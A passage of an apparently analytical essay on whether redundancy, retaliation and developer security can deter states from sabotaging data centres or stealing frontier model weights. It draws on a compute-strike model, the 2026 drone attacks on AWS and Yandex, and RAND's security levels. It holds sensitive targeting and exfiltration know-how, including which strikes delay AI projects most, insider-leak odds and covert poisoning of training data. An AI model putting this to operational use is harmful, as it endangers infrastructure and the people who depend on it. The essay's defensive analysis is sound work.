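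States also resemble the offenders most likely to persist, because they have clear aims, long experience and enough money to learn new methods. Thieves needed about ten years to defeat the immobiliser electronically, but a well-funded intelligence service might defeat a comparable defence much faster. But a government can threaten a state with sanctions or a counter-strike, and neither Nagin's conclusion about arrests nor the short-lived effect of closing booters shows whether such threats deter states.

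The raid on Libya comes closest, but it is a single case from a different kind of conflict. Research on terrorism also includes an option similar to the reassurance that Mazarr and colleagues recommend for states that feel threatened. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) lists policies that make nonviolent action easier alongside those that make attacks harder or destroy a group's resources.

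## How far spare and dispersed computing power blunts a strike

The setback from bombing an AI project depends on how quickly the owner can replace what it lost, so studies of car theft and hijacking cannot show how large it would be. The main estimate comes from a quantitative model of missile strikes on American and Chinese computing power, which estimates how much later the victim would build superintelligence, assuming it keeps trying.

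### How the strike model works

The model has four steps:

1. Set a target. The modeller chooses the amount of effective compute needed to train a model of a given ability, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. Effective compute is the physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a method that needs half as many calculations is worth as much as twice the chips.
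2. Forecast the chips. Global growth comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, who converts all AI chips into equivalents of one Nvidia product, the H100. Public data on data centres supply each country's share and the way its chips are spread over sites. China begins with about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which falls to 9 per cent by the time of the strike because the modeller expects the United States to cut off some imports, smuggling and remote access.
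3. Forecast the software. This part comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. More computing power speeds up software research, since researchers need chips to run experiments and to run the AI systems that help them.
4. Remove the chips that a strike would destroy, and compare the new date for reaching the target with the old one.

The modeller varied the share of a country's computing power that the attacker destroyed, from 50 to 90 per cent, and whether the attacker also hit chip factories. In other versions, the attacker kept destroying new data centres, or the victim's government gave the surviving chips to its leading developer.

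### Data centres, factories or both

In the model, destroying even 90 per cent of a country's present computing power had little effect on the date, because so many new chips were due to arrive. Attacks on chip factories had a peak effect nearly ten times as large. Fewer than a dozen plants make and package the most advanced chips, and the modeller estimates that losing them would remove more than 90 per cent of new computing power for years. Factory attacks worked best early, because stopping the supply made little difference once a developer had nearly enough chips installed.

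As a simplified example, suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and its stock triples every year, as the research group Epoch AI estimates the world's stock did in 2025. One strike destroys 90 per cent of the installed chips. An alternative strike stops 90 per cent of deliveries for two years, after which they return to the original schedule. The table shows how long each strike delays a project that needs 300 units, and would otherwise reach its goal in a year, and one that needs 110, and would otherwise reach its goal in a month.

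| Attack | Delay to the project a year away | Delay to the project a month away |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, once | 3 months | 7 months |
| Chip factories | 13 months | 7 months |
| Both | 14 months | 23 months |
| Both, plus 90 per cent of all later deliveries | 28 months | 31 months |

After the strike on data centres alone, the country is back to 100 units within seven months. It was going to install 200 units in the following year, more than twice what it lost. If the stock were growing by only 50 per cent a year, recovery would take 19 months.

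The full model gave a similar ranking. Adding data centres to a factory attack did not raise the peak delay by much, but it kept the attack useful for longer. Continuous destruction was much more effective, because each further loss hurts research more as the stock approaches zero. The full model also includes software progress, which the example leaves out and which makes late attacks less effective. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Across all the scenarios, the modeller suggests treating strikes as a delay of roughly one to five years.

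These results weaken the case that mutual sabotage can stop a project permanently. They also support redundancy, since a potential attacker has reason to expect little from a single strike.

### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

A government could help its leading AI developer recover faster by giving it chips taken from other companies. The modeller assumed that the developer received 90 per cent of the country's surviving computing power and of all later deliveries, and used everything for AI research. In the model, this nearly cancelled the delay from the combined attack on data centres and factories. After some lighter attacks, the leading project ended up ahead of its original schedule. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the US government into giving an American developer more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

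How large a loss the government could make up for depends on the leader's share of national computing power before the strike. The modeller assumed that the leader initially used 37 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 63 per cent for research. If the leader held 20 per cent of the national total (an invented figure), its research used 12.6 per cent of that total. After a strike that destroyed 86 per cent of the country's chips, 90 per cent of the remainder would equal the same 12.6 per cent. If the leader had held half of the national total, the government could make up for a loss of only 65 per cent.

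The reserve is large now because the leading developers use a minority of the world's AI computing power. It may shrink, since OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese government may use up its country's reserve before any attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that Beijing will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match its American rivals. That would help China compete but leave it with less computing power to reassign after a strike.

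The model also has the transfer happen in the same month as the attack. A real government would need legal authority, and engineers would have to adapt scattered machines that companies had installed for other work. Banks, hospitals and public agencies would lose services they depend on. The transfer protects the AI project but harms almost everyone else who uses the chips, so it would not deter an attacker who wanted to disrupt the economy.

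### What the short delays depend on

The modeller assumes that the victim keeps racing and pays whatever its original schedule requires. Investors and insurers might refuse to back another multibillion-dollar building after an enemy had shown it could destroy one. The government could pay instead, if it took the attack as a sign that the site was valuable enough to rebuild. If neither paid, the delay would be much longer.

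New chips also need a data centre with power and cooling. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on protecting American data centres, says that 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, and names power supply as the main constraint on construction. If a strike destroyed substations and cooling plants along with the chips, the replacement chips could sit in storage.

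The largest uncertainty is probably the pace of software progress. METR, an AI-testing organisation, checked the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The paper found the main conclusions fairly robust but listed the measurement of software progress among the two key uncertainties. On current trends, it projected that software efficiency would rise between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold by 2035. If that gain came at a steady rate over nine years, a country that lost 90 per cent of its chips and received no new ones would make up the loss in three years at the low figure and in just over one at the high figure. Both periods are underestimates, because a country with a tenth of its chips could run fewer experiments and its software would improve more slowly.

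When a project's goal is further off, more of the chips it needs have yet to be made, which makes chip factories more attractive targets than data centres. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later.

The model includes only lost computing power. Dead or frightened researchers, lost records and months of confusion would add to the delay. The results are therefore better evidence about replacing hardware than about how an AI company would recover from a war.

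### What a determined attacker might do instead

Easy replacement should discourage an attacker who can manage only one strike on data centres. To continue the example, suppose each month of delay is worth 5 to the attacker, the chance of success is 60 per cent, and the cost and expected penalty together come to 35. A three-month delay has an expected gain of 9 before costs, so the strike isn't worthwhile. A 23-month delay has an expected gain of 69, so the attacker may prefer a much larger attack to no attack, unless the extra targets raise the cost or reduce the chance of success enough to make that attack unprofitable too.

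Spare and dispersed computing power might blunt a strike. One modeller expects an attacker to face several dozen targets, some with several halls or power connections that must be hit separately. China would find this especially hard, since it would have to destroy more sites than the United States would and is less able to send forces overseas. A campaign on that scale against a nuclear power would be hard to present as a limited warning.

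The ability to replace lost computing power also gives an attacker reason to strike early, while the factories still matter and there are fewer data centres to hit. At that stage the attacker has the least evidence that the project is dangerous, but if it waits for proof, the necessary chips may already be installed. A Lawfare article on Chinese views of AGI argues that Beijing could look for ways to slow American progress if it became convinced that a breakthrough was near, and notes that China has already become more aggressive towards sensitive American supply chains. Destroying Taiwanese factories would also hurt China, whose AI industry relies on chips made there, including smuggled ones. That dependence protects the factories better than any spare data centre, but it will weaken if China learns to make equivalent chips at home.

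An attacker could also strike repeatedly. Barnett and Scher list the viability of repeated sabotage as an open research question and note that states have typically carried out sabotage in wartime. Each new attack would give the victim another chance to retaliate.

People are harder to replace than chips. If a company can restore its computing power in months, a saboteur may gain more by killing, recruiting or intimidating the few engineers who understand the project. Enders and Sandler found that terrorists made the same shift, from attacking buildings to attacking people. A company with redundant hardware therefore also needs to protect its staff and share knowledge widely enough that no engineer is irreplaceable.

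### Training across several sites

The industry is mostly gathering its computing power into large sites. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes "megacampuses" that include an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, and warns that such projects concentrate enormous value in a few fixed places. Spreading the same chips over many sites would reduce how much a single missile could destroy. But the chips in a training run must work together, and distance makes that harder.

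In the usual method, each group of chips processes different data and works out how the model's weights should change. The groups then combine their results and begin the next step with identical weights. For a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, each site must send about 2 terabytes per step, which takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. If the computation in each step takes ten seconds and the chips must wait for the transfer, they sit idle four-fifths of the time.

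Developers can let each site work alone for longer. If the sites exchange results only once every hundred steps, the chips are idle about 4 per cent of the time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need more calculations to reach the same quality. Buying more fibre-optic links reduces the waiting but gives a saboteur more cables to cut.

A run spread over four equal sites in this way could lose one and continue at three-quarters of its speed. But every site holds a full copy of the weights, so dispersal gives spies more places to steal them from. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that doing so could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind.

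The developer could instead give each site a different part of the model, so no single building contains all of it. Data would have to pass between the sites at every step, and losing one site would stop the run until another loaded the missing part from a backup. This design would make the model harder to steal but the run easier to stop by bombing, so the developer has to decide which threat it fears more.

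Better methods will probably make dispersal easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large data centres to become unnecessary eventually, partly because of progress in distributed training. Easier dispersal would help legitimate developers survive a strike, but it would also help a secret project avoid one.

### Sites that fail together

Spare capacity is most useful when the spares fail independently. Two sites that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year have only a 1 per cent chance of both failing, if their failures are independent. But if 2 percentage points of each site's risk come from a fault in equipment they share, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the chance that both fail rises to about 2.7 per cent. Adding a third site with the same equipment reduces the chance of a total failure only to about 2.1 per cent, and no number of further sites can bring it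 below 2 per cent.

AI data centres share many possible causes of failure. Their power units, cooling controllers and fire-suppression systems come from a few vendors, the American Security Project reports, and American companies buy circuit boards, optical parts and liquid-cooling equipment from China. An attacker who found a flaw in a popular controller could use it at sites hundreds of miles apart. Water is another shared weakness, because many data centres rely on small local utilities with outdated control systems and few technical staff. Chinese hackers spent ten months inside the network of a Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and water.

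Data centres can also endanger the grid they share. An intruder who controlled how a large site scheduled its work could suddenly raise or cut its demand by more than 100 megawatts, and the disturbance might spread to other users. More sites on one grid would give such an intruder more targets. Developers can reduce these risks by using different suppliers and separate grids, although this makes training software harder to maintain and gives guards and engineers more systems to learn.

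The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader argument against relying on redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was writing about proposals to put more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and gave three ways in which extra protection can reduce security:

- An added component can cause a failure that defeats the whole system. A new guard might be a terrorist.
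- People who know that others are watching may be less careful themselves.
- An organisation that feels safer may take greater risks.

Additional sites could create three problems for AI developers. They need more administrators, any of whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a spy, a company with 100 administrators has a 39 per cent chance of employing at least one, and a company with 400 has an 87 per cent chance. When several contractors run the sites, each may assume that another will investigate a strange login. A company with a backup site may also accept a dangerous location or postpone repairs at its main site.

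Sagan warns about how redundancy is designed, but he does not show that it usually fails. The number of people with access matters more than the number of sites. A developer could add computing power at a second site without giving anybody there permission to copy the weights, or require two people to approve every transfer. The remaining danger is greater for theft than for sabotage, because a saboteur who wants to stop all the sites still has to reach something they share.

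### The price of spare capacity

The most reliable arrangement, which engineers call 2N, duplicates everything, including power, cooling and AI hardware, and puts the duplicate far enough away to survive a regional disaster. The American Security Project estimates that by 2030 the United States will need at least $500 billion more in computing capacity than currently projected, along with $2 billion more in physical and cyber defences. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate covers accidents and power cuts as well as attacks and comes from an organisation that is arguing for more spending. Still, the extra capacity would cost about 250 times as much as the extra defences, which suggests that a government should pay for guards, audits and better controllers before idle chips.

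Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of a deep underground data centre at several hundred billion dollars, which is of the same order as the whole national programme for extra capacity. Such a centre would also protect only a single site, which would still need power, water and data links from the surface.

Attackers may spend far less than defenders. Harris and Harris investigated the security of American AI projects in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) and concluded that even the best data centres are open to relatively cheap sabotage, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Where a cheap attack can disable an expensive site, fixing the weakness costs less than building a second site with the same flaw.

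Demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so a company can sell its spare computing power until it needs it. But customers may come to depend on that capacity as much as on the main site, and capacity they are using can't take over the work of a site that has been struck. To keep it available as a backup, the company has to sell it on terms that allow it to cut those customers off.

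## What the 2026 attacks on data centres show

In 2026 Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Persian Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres. These two wars provide real cases to compare with the models. The relevant facts in each case are whether the target was hardened or backed up, whether retaliation had already begun, and whether the attacker then stopped, repeated the attack or turned to other targets.

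### Iranian drones and Amazon's cloud

On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on large data centres, though it is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Bank payments and ride-hailing apps in the region stopped working properly.

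The war was a day old. The United States and Israel had started it by striking Iran, according to a press report that BenLurkin (2026) reposted as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, so Iran was itself retaliating. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in late March Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, and that in April a second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged.

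AWS had designed these sites to back each other up. Customers can keep copies in several of a region's availability zones, which are groups of data centres, and carry on if one zone fails. In September the company admitted that the damage had "spanned multiple Availability Zones" and exceeded what this arrangement could withstand, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*.

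This arrangement protects better against accidents than against attacks. Suppose each of two zones has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing both zones is 0.01 per cent. Now suppose an attacker sends drones to both zones, and each strike has an independent 60 per cent chance of disabling its target. The chance of losing both is then 36 per cent. These figures are invented, but a company that decides how many copies it needs from its record of fires and power cuts will have too few for a war.

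Copies outside the region worked much better. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* quotes a September update in which AWS said it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged facilities, but most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. After the March strikes, AWS had urged customers to move. In Bahrain it gave up on data that customers had not moved before the region went offline.

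### Russia and Ukraine

The second set of attacks began in September, when Russia claimed several strikes on data centres in Ukraine. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (CNews, 2026), from a Russian technology news site, lists them along with a later strike on Dnipro. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Ukraine had been attacking the infrastructure of large Russian businesses for months, but not their data centres. Then, on 8 October, Ukrainian drones hit a site belonging to Yandex, the internet company that dominates search, maps and much else in Russia.

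The table lists the attacks in order. The entries for Ukrainian attacks are based on *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) in Vedomosti, a Russian business daily. The entries for Russian attacks are claims by the Russian Defence Ministry, including two reported in Cyprus Mail's *Russia says it struck 7 Ukrainian energy infrastucture facilities* (2026) and Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*.

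| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| September | Russia | At least six sites, including De Novo, New-Telco and United DC |
| Early October | Russia | A bank's data centre in Kyiv |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir |
| 14 October | Russia | An unnamed data centre in Kyiv |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo (under construction) |
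| 18 October | Ukraine | VK, a social-media company |
| November | Russia | MKM Telecom |
| 2 December | Russia | A data centre in Dnipro |

The ministry said that both Kyiv sites handled military intelligence, so the two October entries may describe a single strike.

Yandex had spare capacity, but not enough to make up for losing three sites in four days. Sasovo stopped entirely, Vladimir went offline, and part of Kaluga failed. Kaluga is Russia's largest data centre, with a power capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities.

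Yandex had restored key functions of all its services by the end of October. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) puts the permanent loss in Yandex's cloud business at 2.84 per cent of customer data, perhaps 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing. These figures come from Yandex, which, like AWS, has a commercial interest in making its recovery look good.

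Experts cited by the newspaper Kommersant expected replacing the equipment to take about six months, compared with three weeks for the services. Yandex also withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, and its shares fell slightly, as The Moscow Times reported in *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026).

### Copies beyond the attacker's reach

AWS customers could move to regions that Iran was not attacking. Yandex had six data centres by Meduza's count, and Ukrainian drones reached half of them. The Russian digital ministry helped the company find reserve sites, according to *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026). A backup site within range of the same drones gives the attacker another target, but the attacker may be unable to hit a site abroad without starting another war.

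ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that after the strikes Yandex Cloud switched on backups by default and began spreading its computing over new, separate sites in the Russian regions. Both changes should reduce what Ukraine could gain from another round of strikes. VK may already have benefited from such measures, since its services stayed up after the attack on 18 October, but a lighter strike could also explain this.

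An AI developer would find it far easier to keep spare copies of its data than to replace its chips, especially in a country under sanctions. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, so the storage that Yandex's customers lost could hold some 50,000 copies of it. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because Yandex's three supercomputers, housed at the sites that Ukraine hit, use American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily buy again. Yandex then moved all three machines to a new location, so at least some of the equipment survived. The published estimates of short delays after a strike assume a large supply of new chips, which Russia lacks.

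This redundancy does not seem to have discouraged the attackers. Iran and Ukraine could both have known that large cloud companies keep several sites, and they attacked anyway. They may have expected the backups to fail, as some did. Or they may have thought a few weeks of disruption, a large repair bill and worldwide publicity were worth a handful of drones, even if every customer eventually recovered. Redundancy lowered the attackers' gain, but the attack cost so little that it was still worth making.

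### Threatening the host

When AWS customers moved their workloads abroad, they saved their own services but took business away from the UAE and Bahrain. This kind of redundancy protects customers but does little for the host government, which may still have a lot to lose if its economic plans depend on AI.

Iran has aimed its threats at that weakness. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish countries that cooperate with AI companies Iran considers complicit in attacks on it. He told governments, funds and firms in the region to deny such companies finance, equity, land and energy, and added, "Assist them and face our enforcement." The same month, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, a threat carried by Iranian state television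 in PressTV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026). According to Stephen N R, in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, Rezaei repeated the threat at the end of November and claimed that attacks on American AI infrastructure could cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression.

The two threats conflict. Schelling's conditions for successful coercion include the target's belief that giving in will avert the harm. A Gulf government could do everything Ghalibaf asked and still lose the data centres already on its soil, because Rezaei's condition depends on a decision in Washington. Rezaei's threat is better understood as an attempt by Iran to deter the United States by putting Gulf buildings at risk. It may have some effect through Gulf rulers who lobby American presidents, but nobody outside those conversations can measure that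 effect.

The clearest sign that the attacks affected siting comes from Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is leading a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising the plan, and in late October EnterpriseAM described the idea as a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. The UAE had not made a final decision, and the change was not expected to affect Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase intended for OpenAI, which was due to deliver its first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. The press report that BenLurkin reposted adds that OpenAI had not signed a lease by mid-September.

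Judged by what Iran demanded, its coercion failed. Spreading the campus out would be a precaution and would not meet Iran's demand. The UAE's ambassador to Washington wrote in October that the country's commitments to the United States remained firm. Work continued on more than $100 billion of AI building projects in the Gulf, and Microsoft announced plans to invest over $10 billion in the region by 2030, of which $2 billion was new money.

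The attacks still made the projects more expensive. Insurance costs rose sharply, and Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment. In an invented example, a $30 billion campus earns 10 per cent of its value a year before insurance. If the premium rises from 0.5 to 3 per cent of that value, annual profit falls from $2.85 billion to $2.1 billion, even if Iran launches no more drones. Protection also reduces investors' returns. Nets and jammers are fairly cheap, but missile defences and underground halls are not.

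It is hard to say how much of the hesitation comes from Iran. Gok attributes some delays to a worldwide equipment shortage and warns against treating the war as the main influence on the Gulf's AI plans, because companies also doubt whether the region has enough customers.

Redundancy is useful to the host country if it keeps business there. A dispersed national network does that, though every site would remain within range of Iranian drones. Customers who want safety above all will prefer a copy on another continent, so an operator that promises them easy relocation makes the host's position slightly worse.

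Data centre hosts can come under pressure in peacetime, and spare capacity does not protect the local officials who support these projects. In Indianapolis, someone shot at the home of an official who had backed a local data centre, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

### Retaliation with little left to withhold

On 1 March Iran was already under attack by the two countries most likely to punish it for striking the data centres. The United States could still have escalated, but sparing the data centres would not have stopped the bombing, so the threat of further punishment gave Iran little reason not to strike.

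Russia was in much the same position. Ukraine was already attacking Russian refineries with drones, and it had a limited number of long-range drones to divide among targets. If a wave of drones would do 40 units of damage at a refinery and 60 at a data centre, the threat to attack data centres adds only 20 units to the damage Russia already expects.

President Zelensky presented the attack on Sasovo as retaliation in kind for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, saying "We responded to them", according to UNN's *They struck our data centers, so we responded*. Russia had mocked the victims of its campaign by calling it a "forced digital detox", as Meduza reports in *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Before 8 October, Russian commanders could reasonably have thought their country's data centres were safe. Afterwards they knew they were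 not, but within a week they claimed another strike on Kyiv, and the attacks in November and December followed.

This is the closest the record comes to a test of retaliation, and retaliation did not end the attacks. It is less clear whether it reduced them. The reports name at least six Ukrainian sites in September and only three strikes in the seven weeks from mid-October. That could be a modest success for Ukraine, or it could mean that Russia had already hit the most useful targets or that fewer strikes made the news. The ministry says the sites processed satellite images and intelligence for the Ukrainian army. If that is even partly true, Russia had a military reason to continue regardless of what happened to Yandex.

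No one can show that Ukraine's reply caused the later Russian strikes, since Russia was attacking data centres before Ukraine began. But retaliation in kind uses up part of the threat it carries out. A threat against Yandex gave Russia a reason for restraint while Yandex was intact. By striking Yandex, Ukraine weakened that reason, gave Moscow a grievance of its own and helped to make data centres ordinary targets. Threatening the surviving sites and the ones Yandex rebuilds could still deter Russia, provided Russia believes that Ukraine would spare them in return for restraint. That is harder to believe because Ukraine wants to damage the Russian economy, which Benson describes as the aim of the wider campaign.

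A dispute over energy targets in the same week shows how one country can pressure another by threatening to withhold help. American officials reportedly threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons sales to Ukraine unless it stopped attacking Russian oil refineries, according to KSL's *Russia hits no energy targets in Ukraine for first time*. On 11 October President Trump announced an "energy ceasefire", and two days later Zelensky said that Ukraine had hit no refineries since. Ukraine depended on American help and would lose it only if it continued the attacks, whereas its own threats against Russia set no such condition. Russia never confirmed any agreement. Its Defence Ministry listed no energy targets on 13 October and seven on the 14th.

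### From open war to covert sabotage

A government that wanted to slow a foreign AI laboratory in peacetime would probably hide its part in an attack, which weakens any threat of punishment. But it would also have trade, diplomatic relations and its own undamaged data centres to lose, which makes the threat more effective if the victim can identify the attacker. The wars of 2026 do not show which effect is larger, because the attackers acted more or less openly and had already lost much of what they would have had in peacetime.

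The attacks tested hardening even less. None of the targets is known to have had nets, jammers or underground halls of its own. "Data centers are soft targets," Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM, adding that anyone can find them on Google Maps. G42 and the Saudi company Humain announced plans to strengthen their sites only later. Microsoft, Oracle and Google also run data centres in the region, so determining whether protection influenced Iran would require knowing why it chose Amazon's.

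Most of the services that failed were ordinary cloud computing. A bank can resume on rented servers in another country, but an AI developer in the middle of a training run needs thousands of specialised chips wired together, and another region may have no such cluster free. The developer could therefore recover more slowly than AWS's customers did, even if it lost no data.

Physical attacks are at least easy to detect. Yandex's engineers knew within hours which buildings had stopped working and could begin moving services elsewhere. But if a saboteur secretly corrupted a model's training data, the developers might keep copying the damaged model to all their backup sites.

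## Whether developers' security can discourage theft and covert sabotage by states

A government that steals model weights or corrupts a training run over a computer network usually hopes the developer won't find out. Unlike the victims of a drone strike, the developer has to rely on its own security to detect the attack as well as to stop it.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for measuring developers' security comes from a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors on protecting model weights from theft. They interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to get at the weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. They sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level to match each. The classes describe operations, so one intelligence service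 might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

| Level | What it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login, access rules, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal staff (OC3) | Fewer copies, fewer people with access, software for using the weights that makes copying harder, two independent layers of security |
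| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage cut off from every outside network, supervised access for everyone, only the most reliable suppliers, eight layers |

Confidential computing protects the weights while a chip is using them, so that even someone who controls the machine has difficulty reading them.

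The layers are a form of redundancy. If each independently stops half of all intruders, two layers let a quarter through, four let through about 6 per cent, and eight let through 0.4 per cent. But a shared weakness limits the benefit, as it does for data centres with the same faulty controller. An intruder might recruit someone who can switch off every layer.

The experts agreed that insiders are a serious danger, but not on how many employees should be able to read the weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Nevo gives an example in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. If a company is 98 per cent sure that each of 50 employees is loyal and lets them all read the weights, the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. If two people must approve every copy, a leak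 requires at least two disloyal employees. The chance of having at least two is 26 per cent, and they would also have to find each other.

Because model weights are large, limiting how fast data can leave the hardware slows their theft. Copying a 2-terabyte model takes 40 seconds over a fast link but 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, which is still enough for more than 100,000 words of answers each second. RAND's experts hotly debated whether such limits work in practice. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought them ineffective and harmful.

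### What developers had reached by 2026

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still listed several of the necessary tools as work to be done, ranking confidential computing fourth among their priorities for AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. It is therefore unlikely that any developer had fully reached SL5 in 2026. The two assessments are not independent, because Nevo and one of his co-authors on the RAND assessment also worked on the later one.

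It is much harder to say which lower level a given developer had reached. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh on the same list, so a company that claimed to meet SL3 or SL4 had no widely accepted way to prove it. The lack of proof matters to customers and regulators, and it also weakens deterrence, because an attacker who doubts the claim won't be deterred by it.

### Whether a developer can afford to stop the best attackers

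Some people think that developers cannot keep out the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Brundage half-jokingly calls them "security doomers" and sets out their case before answering it.

Their case is serious. An intruder has many possible ways in and needs only one. States can also spend heavily. The Stuxnet operation against Iran reportedly cost about $1 billion. When Brundage wrote, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, the leading AI companies were only a few months ahead of their closest competitors. A company that halved its pace of research for security, or annoyed its researchers into joining a competitor, could lose the lead it was trying to protect. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. Brundage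 adds that the companies admitted they could not yet stop sophisticated state attackers, and that some did not aim to.

Brundage replies that he would defend less, concentrating on the weights of the most capable models and accepting that many research ideas will leak, because an engineer can carry one away in their head. Almost nobody who uses a model needs direct access to its weights, so a developer could lock them in a kind of vault that lets only questions and answers pass. Governments could fund the research, and companies could share the results, which would lower the cost for each of them. Brundage points out that people have protected nuclear weapons for decades, and that they routinely keep the private keys behind secure internet connections safe even though billions of people depend on them.

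These precedents support trying, but they don't show that the vault will work. A private key is a short string of characters that can stay in one guarded device, whereas the weights of a popular model are in use on thousands of chips all day, so far more equipment, software and staff come near them. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the measures in SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

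Brundage considers security successful if stealing a model's weights costs much more than training an equivalent model. The required cost of theft therefore rises as models become more expensive to train. A $1 billion theft makes no sense for a state that could train the same model for $500 million, but it is a bargain if training would cost $5 billion. A state that cannot buy enough chips may be unable to train an equivalent model at any price, so the test is hardest to meet against the countries that American export controls restrict.

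Intelligence services reuse their tools many times, so the next attack costs much less than the first, as RAND notes. Developers who assume that each theft would cost China another $1 billion will overestimate how well their defences deter China.

### What imperfect security achieves

A developer that falls short of SL5 can still change an attacker's calculation, most simply by shutting out weaker attackers. Eight of the 38 attack routes in RAND's list are probably available only to operations in the top two classes, so a developer that closed the other 30 would have few opponents left apart from states. That would make attribution easier, because investigators could start with a handful of governments instead of hundreds of criminal groups. This advantage shrinks if a government hires criminals or sells them its tools.

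Better security also makes states use tools they would prefer to keep. The most valuable of these are zero-days, software flaws unknown to the manufacturer. A zero-day loses much of its value once a defender sees it in use and the manufacturer fixes it. Suppose a spy agency values keeping one for future operations at $20 million. Using it against a developer with a 5 per cent chance of noticing has an expected cost of $1 million. If that chance is 40 per cent, the expected cost rises to $8 million, or $32 million for an attack that needs four such flaws.

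That is still a small price for a model that cost hundreds of millions to train, so losing the tools is unlikely by itself to deter a determined state. China may have an especially large supply of such tools. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers.

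Detection may help most, because it makes threats of punishment more effective. The table uses invented figures for a state that values the weights at 400. In the middle row, the developer blocks more attacks but is no better at catching the attacker.

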